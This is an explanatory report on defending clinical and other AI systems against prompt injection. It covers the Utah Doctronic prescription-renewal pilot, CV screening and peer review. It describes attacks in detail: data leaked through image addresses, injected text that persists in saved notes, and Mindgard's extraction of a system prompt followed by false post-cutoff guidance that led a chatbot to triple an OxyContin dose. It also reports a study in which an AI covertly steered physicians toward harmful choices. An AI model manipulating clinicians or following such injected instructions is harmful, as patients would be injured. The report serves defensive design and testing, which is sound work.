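| No warfarin | Accepts it | Flags nothing | Shows the omission |

The database contains only general facts about drugs, so it can't detect a plausible dose that is wrong for this woman. It also can't warn about an interaction with a drug that the note leaves out. The dosing record catches all three errors, but only if it is up to date. Warfarin doses change after blood tests, and a pharmacy label may say only "take as directed". When the note and the record differ, the patient may be right, so the software should send the discrepancy to a pharmacist rather than overwrite her answer.

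Companies have started to sell dose checks as products. Hughes reports in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (2026) that the clinical AI company Doximity released research in which its new dose-verification tool outperformed general models. Doximity has a commercial interest in that result. Even a perfect tool would need the patient's record to catch the 6 mg error.

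For some parts of the output, the clinic can replace the model's wording with sentences written by clinicians. They could write one for each level of urgency and have the model choose among them, much as the leaflet chatbot chooses passages. The model then can't invent a reassurance or recommend a drug. It can still choose "routine appointment" for a man with chest pain, and he or his doctor may trust the sentence more because a clinician wrote it. Approved wording also covers only the situations its writers foresaw.

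None of these controls gives the model medical knowledge it lacks. AnemiaCare HD took only closed values as input and still recommended wrong doses until its developers gave it the full protocol.

### Output that triggers an action or leaks data

The intake assistant has no tools for booking or prescribing, but other software may act on what it writes. If the booking system sorts patients by the urgency field, what the assistant writes there determines who waits. A hospital may add such a connection years after approving the assistant as a system that only writes notes. The hospital should keep a list of every program that reads the note, and treat writing any field those programs act on as an action by the model.

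The usual control is to require a person's approval before any consequential action. Approval works best when the screen shows the action, such as "move this patient from today to 14 January", and not just the note that led to it. A clinician who approves 40 such changes a day may still stop reading them. Software can also limit an action in advance, for example by letting a note raise a patient's priority but never lower it.

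Leaks can occur when a screen displays the output. Many programs turn web addresses in a model's answer into links or images. An address can contain data as well as the name of a server, so an output that puts a patient's diagnosis into an image address can disclose it in three steps:

1. The clinician opens the note.
2. The browser requests the image from the server named in the address.
3. The server's owner reads the diagnosis in the log of requests.

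An image in the model's output usually loads without a click, unlike a link. The browser sends the data when it loads the image, so the model needs no tool to send it. A model that can only write text is therefore more dangerous than it appears.

Blocking it is fairly simple. The clinic can display notes as plain text, remove web addresses and tell the browser to load images only from the hospital's own servers. If patients need a link to a leaflet, the model can return the leaflet's number and software can insert the address from a fixed list.

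The block has gaps where the hospital makes exceptions. An approved server may forward requests to other servers or host pages where outsiders can see what arrives. A clinician can also copy an address from plain text into a browser.

A model's output can leak private information even when it is accurate and contains no web address to block. Suppose a patient told her doctor in confidence that she was pregnant, and the assistant includes this in its summary of her history. If her husband can read her notes online, he can learn of the pregnancy from the summary. To prevent this, software has to check who can read each note and leave out details those readers aren't allowed to see. This is difficult with free text, because a sentence can imply a pregnancy without using the word.

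### Notes that later prompts read as fact

Stored injection depends on an outside instruction appearing to come from the hospital. This happens when the assistant copies an instruction from an outside letter into a saved note, which software may trust more than it would trust the letter.

Ordinary mistakes can spread in the same way. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a study in which generative AI built into hospital records regularly invented clinical details and ignored most of the patient's record. Notes from prescribing systems, such as the one on trial in Utah, pose the same risk if doctors or other models rely on them later.

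How long an injected sentence survives depends partly on how much of the record the assistant reads. Suppose one saved note contains the sentence, and each time the assistant reads it there is a chance r that the new note repeats it. If the assistant reads only the most recent note, the sentence has to survive every copy, so the chance that it appears in the nth later note is

P = rⁿ

If the assistant reads the whole record, the first copy is always there to repeat. The chance that at least one of the next n notes contains the sentence is then at least

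P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

if the visits are independent. With r at 25%, close to the rate at which one model in Liu and colleagues' experiment repeated a planted diagnosis, the sentence appears in the third later note 1.6% of the time under the first design. Under the second, at least one of the next three notes repeats it 58% of the time. Reading only the latest note would, however, also make the assistant forget real allergies and old operations.

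Small changes may build up unnoticed, whereas a large one would attract attention. *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* describes a simulation of administrative AI in primary care with 1,000 synthetic patients, in which each system's output feeds back into the others. The researchers tried eight kinds of attack, some of them on several systems at once. Only one kind crossed their threshold for clinical relevance, and it changed values by 1% at a time over 100 cycles. A check that compares each note with the previous one could miss such a drift. The simulation shows that this pattern is possible but does not establish that it occurs in real clinics.

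The matching control is to label text that a model wrote and keep the label with it. For each statement, the record would show whether a model or a person wrote it, which source it came from and whether anyone has checked it. FHIR already has a resource type, called Provenance, for recording where an entry came from. When the assistant builds its next prompt, software can use these labels in several ways:

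- It takes blood results, doses and diagnoses from the original entries, never from an earlier model-written note.
- It places model-written text in a slot for untrusted data.
- It leaves out model-written statements that have no other source.

A label that marks text as AI-written has to control what the software does, because the words "written by AI" in a prompt may have no effect on a model, just as role tags may have none.

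Labels can also be lost when text is copied. If a clinician copies a sentence from the assistant's note into a letter, it appears to be human-written, and the next hospital receives no record of where it came from. Signing a note creates a similar problem. The hospital may want to count a signed note as checked, but the specialists in the PreA trial spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. A signature after 15 seconds shows that someone saw the note, but it is little evidence that the statements in it are true. It would be safer to let clinicians confirm individual findings that matter, such as an allergy, and leave the rest labelled as unchecked.

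### An experiment on steering physicians

All these controls leave some errors for the clinician to catch. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (October 2026) measured how well physicians did when an AI was trying to mislead them. The 225 physicians, from 42 countries, all worked in neurocritical care, which treats life-threatening conditions of the brain and nervous system. They made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions in anonymised cases from their field, which they discussed with an AI.

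Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions. In the aligned condition, the researchers told the model to steer the physician towards options that experts had agreed were correct. In the adversarial condition, they told it to steer towards options the experts had agreed were harmful. Across 2,485 decisions, physicians made harmful choices 2% of the time with the aligned AI and 49% of the time with the adversarial one. Correct choices fell from 83% to 25%.

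With the adversarial AI, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 with the aligned AI. Of those 190, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

The researchers instructed the model to steer physicians, so the experiment provides no evidence about how often an injection would make a model do so. It measures what physicians notice and do when a model is already following such instructions. This corresponds to the last term in the earlier formula for the chance of harm, which is the chance that someone acts on a harmful answer.

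It would be wrong to use 49% as the value of that term for the intake assistant. The model in the experiment could respond to a physician's doubts over several turns, whereas the assistant writes one half-page note and cannot reply. But a specialist with 15 seconds to read the note has little chance to develop doubts. The comparison also overstates how much worse physicians did with the adversarial AI than they would have done alone. The aligned AI was steering them too, so some of the difference in correct decisions reflects the loss of good advice. The experiment had no condition in which physicians worked alone, so the size of that share is unknown.

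Laypeople seem to be vulnerable in a similar way, which matters for systems that answer patients directly. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, including which weight-loss medicine to choose. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option raised the odds that people preferred it roughly five- to eightfold. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful. A clinic therefore can't rely on patients' satisfaction ratings to detect a manipulated chatbot.

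Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, however, reports that experienced primary care physicians were much more resilient than other users when an AI made mistakes. The two results may be compatible, because an expert can find a mistake implausible, but deliberately misleading output can be tailored to the person reading it. If that explains the difference, studies of ordinary AI errors will overestimate how well clinicians resist an attack.

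This also suggests that schemas and approved wording can do more than prevent mistakes. A compromised model has much less room to argue in a note that lists findings with their sources than in an open conversation, though it can still omit or falsify a finding.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's advice

One proposal is that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the model's. Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first were more likely to defer to it, which suggests the proposal may help. But clinicians who defer less may also reject correct suggestions, so the effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right.

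*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 physicians in the United States. One group could use a customised GPT-4 from the start of each case. The other group wrote down their own answers first, then read the model's analysis and could revise their answers.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources, no AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
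| AI first | 85% |

The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the parts of the test that would most affect a patient, the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Taken alone, the trial is an argument against deciding first, but the AI was accurate and nobody had told it to mislead, so physicians who deferred to it usually gained. When physicians who decided first revised their answers, their scores on those parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. If the model had been adversarial, the same willingness to revise would have lowered their scores.

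An experiment with an unreliable AI was hardly more encouraging. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes how 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI's advice became progressively worse. Recording their own judgment first did not improve the physicians' overall accuracy. Deciding first may still help against deliberate steering, since it gives physicians an answer to compare with the advice, but neither experiment tested whether it does.

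The order in which the physician and the model answer also affects the model's output. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from Everett and colleagues' trial, the model's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them. When the model answered first, the lists overlapped completely in only 3%. The model had been instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view. A clinic that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the physician's answer from the model and use software to compare the two. This would remove one more source of free text from the model's context.

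If the specialist has to form her own view before seeing the intake assistant's note, she must read the patient's answers, because she hasn't met the patient. The note exists to save her that work. A clinic could limit the extra step to cases where the note proposes a low urgency. A nurse would read the patient's answers and choose an urgency before seeing the assistant's proposal. If the two ratings differed, the patient would get the more urgent one until a doctor had looked at the case. An injection that lowered the assistant's rating would then fail unless the nurse also rated the case too low. The nurse would still miss a danger that appears in the record but not in the patient's answers.

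### Training, explanations and second readers

Training clinicians to use AI does not seem to be enough. Bihorac describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o, after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with accurate advice. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some physicians in the group with planted errors may never have seen one. Because every participant took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

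One of the planted errors suggests how software and physicians could better divide the work of checking. A woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is usually fatal, and cited an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity, that the physicians had never received. A hurried reader might assume that the test was in the record. Software can look for it in a fraction of a second, as Eminovic and colleagues' rules did for radiology reports. The physician could then spend her time judging whether the real findings support the diagnosis, which software can't do.

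Explanations are a less reliable aid, and they help a reviewer only if she can check them against something the model did not write. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave AI explanations to some of 111 medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, which Bihorac also describes, biased AI predictions reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 457 American clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss.

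A second model can also review the output. Wu and colleagues had models revise their own answers, revise one another's, or combine several answers into one. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and some combinations made the advice worse. Models from different companies did somewhat better together than a model reviewing itself, probably because they make different mistakes. This kind of review is a reasonable control for ordinary errors, but it is weaker against a false finding in the record because every reviewer reads the same record.

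Combining a clinician's independent work with the model's looks more promising. In another part of the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians cases randomly assigned to three conditions: no AI, a chat with GPT-5.4, or any resource they liked. Physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI, but they left out many good recommendations the AI had made. If they had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the AI.

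Combining all of the clinician's and the model's recommendations is safe only if the model has not been manipulated. If an injection makes the model omit a test or warning, the combined plan still contains it, provided the clinician thought of it. But if an injection makes the model recommend a dangerous drug, the combined plan includes that drug. A hospital could accept warnings and simple tests from either source but require separate support for any new medicine. The trial did not test such a rule, and unnecessary tests also have drawbacks.

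Doctors who review a model's output in a clinic work under worse conditions than those in any of these experiments. Everett and colleagues' physicians spent more than ten minutes on each case. Manipulated notes may also be extremely rare. If one in 10,000 were manipulated, a doctor who read 20 notes a day would see one about every two years, after thousands that gave her no reason for suspicion. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, so even repeated errors may not make her more careful.

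Doctors may also have a legal incentive to agree with the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice case. A doctor who distrusts a note then has a personal reason to follow it. The hospital can reduce that pressure by making it easy for doctors to record why they disagreed, and by stating in its policy that the assistant's proposals should not be presumed right.

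## Restricted designs in prescribing, recruitment and peer review

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system owned by Doctronic, a New York telehealth company. The system interviews them and decides whether to approve the request. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. The design combines a closed list of drugs, checks against outside databases and review by doctors. Unlike most of the medical experiments, the system has users with a reason to mislead it.

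### How a renewal works

The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025. Schedule B of the agreement, which Doctronic wrote as its proposal and must follow, describes these steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
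2. The patient photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle. Image recognition reads the drug and dose, and the system matches the name on the label to the verified identity.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
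5. The AI applies clinical guidelines, then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a doctor.
6. The pharmacist receives a renewal marked as coming from an AI system, and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The AI's decision has only two outcomes, as in the action-selector pattern. However, the photograph and the interview both bring in untrusted material, because a label can have any words printed on it and the patient answers in free text.

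Schedule B reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors check every decision before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, they check every decision afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

### Mindgard's attack on the public chatbot

Doctronic also runs a free public chatbot that answers health questions and can connect users to a doctor by video. Mindgard, a London security firm, tested it in January. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that after researchers gave the chatbot invented regulatory updates, it accepted that authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines, tripled the usual dose of OxyContin (a brand of oxycodone) and reclassified methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment.

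MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* explains why the false updates were convincing. The researchers first got the chatbot to reveal parts of its system prompt, including its knowledge cutoff of June 2024. They then attributed new guidance to a made-up medical authority and dated it after the cutoff, so the model could not contradict it from memory. The attack combined direct injection with false clinical content and relied on the kind of authoritative source that worked best in MedMisBench.

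Most of the changes lasted for only one conversation, but SC Media reports that the researchers also found a way to use SOAP notes, a standard format for clinical records, to make changes persist. This is potentially the more serious finding, because a dangerous dose in a properly formatted note may mislead a doctor as well as the chatbot. Doctronic told Axios that, nationwide, a licensed physician reviews every prescription before authorising it, but a physician who relies on the note may miss the dangerous dose.

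Mindgard sells tools for finding such weaknesses, so it benefits from publicity about them. However, Doctronic accepts that the chatbot produced unsafe text, which supports Mindgard's main result. Mindgard told Axios that it reported the flaws on 23 and 27 January, and that Doctronic closed the support request both times.

### The reply from Doctronic and the state

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told MedCity News that the renewal service is "structurally different" from the chatbot Mindgard tested. The service can renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, from a list of 190 that excludes controlled substances. It checks doses and interactions against external databases and can't change a dose. Cases with unusual behaviour go to a doctor. He argued that a researcher might get the chatbot to promise OxyContin, but that this would not produce a prescription.

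Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version exists. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sided with Doctronic, concluding on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. That may be right, but Mindgard was concerned about atypical users.

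Pavelle's argument about OxyContin is sound if ordinary software enforces the drug list, and Pavelle says that the chatbot cannot change the code that limits prescriptions. If the list were only an instruction in the model's prompt, as the closed fields of the public AnemiaCare HD appear to be, an injection might get past it.

Accounts of the source of the drug data are less consistent. Pavelle said that the service gets the patient's list of medicines from medical records and also checks a state prescription database. Schedule B describes a photograph and a Surescripts query, and a later state memo also treats Surescripts as the source. The difference matters because a dispensing record shows which medicines a patient collected, while a medical record may show that a doctor has since told the patient to stop taking one of them.

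### Requests the design can and cannot stop

The table applies the design in Schedule B, with the database checks Pavelle describes, to six things that could go wrong.

| Problem | Would the design stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a controlled or unlisted drug | Yes | The drug is not on the list |
| A request for a higher dose | Yes, if software takes the dose from the dispensing record | The AI has no power to change a prescription |
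| A forged label for a listed drug | Probably | Surescripts should show no matching prescription |
| Renewal of a drug that a doctor has stopped | Not reliably | The old prescription may still look active |
| A false answer about symptoms or side effects | No | The patient is often the only source |
| A misleading note for the reviewing doctor | No | The drug and dose in the note can both be correct |

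The forged label is only "probably" because Schedule B specifies what happens when Surescripts holds a newer prescription, but not when it holds none.

Suppose a man takes apixaban, a blood thinner on the list, and has started buying ibuprofen at a supermarket for a sore knee. Taking both raises his risk of serious bleeding. If he forgets to mention the ibuprofen, or hides it for fear of losing his prescription, every check still passes. The label is genuine, Surescripts confirms the dose, and the interaction database finds nothing because the ibuprofen was never entered.

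An injection could produce the same result even if the patient answered truthfully, by making the AI record "no other medicines" or choose renewal over referral. The drug and dose would not change, so the limits that stop the OxyContin attack would not apply.

Pavelle told MedCity News that he doubted there was a large black market for statins, and few people would bother to deceive the system for drugs with no resale value. A patient's usual motive is probably more mundane, such as avoiding an appointment or a blood test, and the patient can do that without prompt injection by falsely answering "no" to a question.

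### What a dispensing record leaves out

In a memo of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to require access to each patient's full medical record. The record may include blood results, blood pressure, a recent pregnancy, allergies and hospital letters, none of which a dispensing record reliably shows. The office acknowledged that this information matters most for chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

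The office still recommended against making access compulsory. It noted that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a doctor's approval, and cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. It proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who declined why.

Part of the memo's argument for the softer rule is weak. It relies on the claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but a few pages later the memo proposes that patients on apixaban have current laboratory results on file and that patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

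The proposed safeguards differ in how much they depend on the patient. For blood thinners, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent use of drugs such as ibuprofen, and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. These questions would remind the man who forgot about his ibuprofen, but they would not stop a patient determined to say "no". The laboratory results and a compulsory visit to a doctor at about 90 days protect better against false answers because they do not rely on the patient's honesty.

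Full records would also bring a new risk, because the letters and notes in them could carry an indirect injection. To reduce that risk, Doctronic could have software copy only the values a renewal needs, such as kidney function and the date of the last visit. But the AI would then miss a hospital letter saying that a doctor had stopped the drug, unless a person or a quarantined model read the letter first.

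### Independent evidence and the company's word

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Outsiders could manipulate the public chatbot | Mindgard's tests, whose main result Doctronic accepts |
| The renewal service is a separate, restricted system | Doctronic's statements, supported in part by the agreement |
| The drug list is suitable | Review by clinicians whom the state consulted |
| The AI's decisions are usually appropriate | Reviews by Doctronic's own doctors |
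| There were no serious incidents in about the first three months | Reports to the state from Doctronic and the public |
| The renewal service resists manipulation | No published independent test |

Doctronic told Axios that it runs ongoing adversarial tests, but it has not published results for the renewal service. The benchmarks in Schedule B cover approval rates, agreement with doctors, technical success, referrals, speed and patient satisfaction, but none measures resistance to manipulation.

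Schedule B also cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which Doctronic's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's chief executives co-wrote the study, and planning urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), an opinion article, argues that agreeing with clinicians in a structured evaluation is different from withstanding adversarial input. It describes the separate live system as reassuring but not conclusive.

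The state has released results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious. Out of every 100 requests, the doctors wanted more information about roughly six of the recommended renewals and would have renewed about nine of the prescriptions that the AI referred.

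This is good evidence that the AI is not reckless with ordinary patients. It provides little evidence about false answers, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient hid a side effect, the AI and the doctor could agree and both be wrong. To find such cases, someone would have to call a sample of patients or compare their answers with their full medical records.

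The first phase is also limited by its number of patients. If one patient in 10,000 tried to manipulate the system, there would be only a 2.5% chance that the first 250 included such a patient. The first phase can reveal common mistakes, but a deliberate attack test would find vulnerability to manipulation far more efficiently.

Random review would not catch much manipulation later, either. If doctors review 5% of renewals, it would take 14 manipulated renewals before they were more likely than not to see one, and at 10% it would take seven. A doctor who saw one would still have to notice that something was wrong. Doctronic could improve the odds by deliberately choosing some cases for review, such as those in which a patient changed an answer after learning that it would lead to a referral.

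Outside scrutiny has begun. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists a third-party evaluation and validation of the reported data. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also mentioned an independent review in August 2026. Neither source gives results or mentions attack tests.

### The medical board's letter and the pilot's status

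The state's AI director discussed the pilot with the Utah Medical Licensing Board in March 2026. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

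The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) emphasises that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This is a fair answer about current risk, but not about the third phase, in which most renewals would have no such review. The state promised to involve the board more closely, and the two have since set up a joint working group.

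The American College of Physicians (2026) shared the board's concerns and wrote to it in June to urge strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the federal Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

In August the pilot was still in its first phase, and accounts of the second phase differed. The agreement requires doctors to review every decision for 1,000 patients after it is made, and the state's letter in April described a review soon after each prescription. Fierce Healthcare, however, reported that the company would sample 10% of cases. If that report is correct, about nine tenths of the planned second-phase reviews would not take place.

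Doctronic also wants to make the system less cautious and to add drugs, possibly including some injectable ones. Both changes could help patients, but a less cautious system may refer fewer of them to a doctor, and referral is the main protection when a patient's answers conflict. The company should therefore repeat any attack tests after each change. TechTarget describes a commentary in which Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", where a vendor substantially changes an accepted product without the scrutiny it first received.

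Utah's other pilots let AI do more than Doctronic's does. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reported in October that Nolla Health had state permission to pilot AI that issues initial prescriptions, including for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, also lists Legion and August AI. Doctronic's best defence against Mindgard is that its system can only repeat what a clinician has already decided. Nolla can't use that defence, because an initial prescription has no earlier decision to repeat.

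### Scoring job applications separately

Recruiters face a similar problem with CVs, since applicants write the text that a model uses to judge them. If a recruiter puts 200 CVs into one prompt and asks for the best five, an instruction hidden in one CV could lower the ratings of the other 199.

The map-reduce pattern prevents this, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include CV screening among their case studies. For each CV, a separate copy of the model could fill in years of relevant experience, highest qualification and a score from 0 to 10 for each requirement. Conventional software would then rank the applicants. The score of applicant i is

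scoreᵢ = f(CVᵢ, job description)

Each copy of the model receives only one applicant's CV, so no applicant can alter anyone else's score, provided that each copy starts with an empty context and software tracks which CV belongs to whom.

Scoring applicants separately stops them from changing each other's scores. They can still raise their own scores with a hidden instruction or an invented job, which can push others down the ranking. Suppose three people score 9, 8 and 6, and the top two get interviews. If the third raises her score to 10, the other scores stay the same, but the person with 8 loses his interview.

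A CV can sway a model without containing instructions or false claims, so an injection filter would find nothing to remove. In the hiring simulation in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), models favoured CVs they had written themselves, and applicants who used the recruiter's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Fixed fields for facts such as dates and qualifications should help, because polished wording influences them less than it influences an overall score.

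Several of the medical measures carry over to recruitment. Software can calculate the ranking from the fields, and the recruiter can check a degree with the university, much as the clinic checks a dose with a pharmacy. But a clinic can err on the side of urgency, for example by recording chest pain if any source reports it. Recruitment has no equivalent, because giving one applicant the benefit of the doubt can deprive another of an interview.

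Recruiters should also expect more attacks than clinics, because every applicant benefits from a higher score, while most people who write referral letters have nothing to gain from misleading the hospital's software. But recruiters normally interview applicants before making an offer, which may expose a false claim about experience.

### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

Researchers have already tried to influence peer review with prompt injection. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 14 institutions in eight countries. Their authors had used white or tiny text to tell AI systems to review the papers favourably.

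One author defended the hidden instruction as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin (2025) analysed 18 papers containing such instructions in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, and rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. An author could catch these reviewers by instructing the AI to include a harmless, unusual phrase in the review, without influencing its verdict.

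Conference organisers have since used that kind of trap. The organisers of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had condemned hidden requests for good reviews as scientific misconduct, whether or not they worked, and compared them to offering a reviewer a bribe. For the 2026 conference, the organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers telling AI models to include particular phrases in their reviews. They then rejected nearly 500 papers whose authors had used AI to review other submissions after agreeing not to. The exercise shows that hidden text can change reviews in practice, but not how often, because AI-written reviews without the phrases would look like human ones.

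Lin notes that Elsevier prohibits AI in peer review, while Springer Nature permits limited use if the reviewer discloses it. A ban prevents prompt injection only if reviewers obey it, and the ICML rejections suggest that many do not.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had a range of models review 1,000 papers submitted to a 2024 machine learning conference. Simple injections raised acceptance rates to as high as 100%, but many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers without any injection. This left little room for the rates to rise, and it makes those models poor reviewers even when nobody attacks them.

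Manipulated reviews also affect authors who did nothing wrong. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) estimated in a simulation that manipulating 5% of reviews could push 12% of papers out of the top 30%. As with the CVs, reviewing each paper separately does not protect authors competing for a limited number of places.

A journal can remove most hidden text by turning each page into an image and extracting the words from it, so that the model receives roughly what a person would see. A hospital could treat imported letters in the same way. The method doesn't remove visible exaggeration, and it is of limited use against an invented result that looks genuine.

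Fixed fields help less in peer review than in prescribing. A renewal depends on a drug, a dose and a set of answers, and software can check many of these. Judging a paper means assessing its whole argument, so the author's text can still determine the score even if the form only allows a number from 1 to 10.

The journal may also have no control over the model. If a reviewer pastes a manuscript into a public chatbot, none of the journal's templates, filters or separate contexts applies. Similarly, the safeguards in a hospital's own assistant do not apply when a doctor pastes an outside letter into a personal chatbot account.

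## Testing the remaining risk, and what regulators require

None of these designs removes all the risk, so a hospital that adopts one has to justify accepting the rest. It can start by listing the ways the system could harm a patient and what prevents each one. Ordinary software can rule out some harms. For example, if the intake assistant has no booking tool, no letter can make it book an appointment. Where prevention depends on a model's judgment, the hospital can only measure how often the model fails.

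If a defence is meant to guarantee that an action is blocked, a single failure disproves the guarantee and points to a bug that a developer can fix. A failure rate of 2% describes how one model responded to particular attacks, and a new attack may succeed more often. If a vendor advertises that its product blocks 99.5% of forbidden tool calls, the hospital should ask why the figure isn't 100%, because software that checks every call against a list should block them all.

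| Claim about the intake assistant | What it depends on | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot prescribe or order tests | Software | Replace the model with a script that tries to, and check that every attempt fails |
| Its note can raise a patient's priority but never lower it, if the clinic adds that rule | Software | Try every pair of old and new urgency ratings |
| An instruction in a letter does not remove a symptom from the note | The model | Attack trials |
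| The specialist notices a wrong note | A person | A trial with planted errors |

### Testing closed inputs

To test whether a form is closed, a tester bypasses the web page and sends invalid values directly to the server. These might include a code that isn't on the list, a sentence in a numeric field, or 50 answers to a question that allows three. Fuzz testing automates this by generating large numbers of malformed requests. The server can also rebuild each finished prompt from the codes and the approved template, and cancel the call if the two versions differ by even one character.

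The model's answers need a separate test. If each answer took two seconds and the hospital ran 100 calls at a time, it could test all 2.4 million prompts of the medicines page in under 14 hours. Software could check every answer for required warnings, and pharmacists could read a sample.

A model may answer the same prompt differently next time, so even this exhaustive run covers only the answers the model gave during it. The hospital could solve that problem by storing the checked answers and showing those to patients instead of calling the model again. Later changes to the model would then not affect what patients read.

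The six inputs of AnemiaCare HD allow about 198 billion combinations, which would take 125 years to test at the same speed, so testers have to sample. A random sample estimates the overall error rate, but it may contain few cases near the thresholds where the protocol's advice changes. Testers should therefore add cases just below, at and just above each threshold. For example, the protocol stops the ESA when haemoglobin is above 12.5 g/dL, so the tests should include 12.4, 12.5 and 12.6.

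### Testing confined text

For a design that confines untrusted text, the developer lists every route from an outside source to a model, a tool or a saved record. A tester puts a different nonsense word in each source, such as an imported letter, a file name and the display name of a drug code, and searches every prompt and tool call for those words. If the word from the letter appears in the context of a model that should never read letters, the design has a gap. Finding none of the words is weaker evidence that the design works, because a model can paraphrase a letter and leave out the nonsense word. The developer also has to trace in the code which variables feed each prompt.

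Testers can check the limits on a model's actions without a successful injection. They replace the model with a short script that requests every forbidden action, such as sending a record to an outside address, and confirm that the software blocks each one. The script behaves like a fully compromised model, so the result doesn't depend on how well any particular model resists attack.

The script can also produce harmful outputs that the design permits, such as "chest pain: no" for every patient, so that the hospital can see how far a wrong value gets before a check or a person stops it.

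### Attack trials and the 300-trial bound

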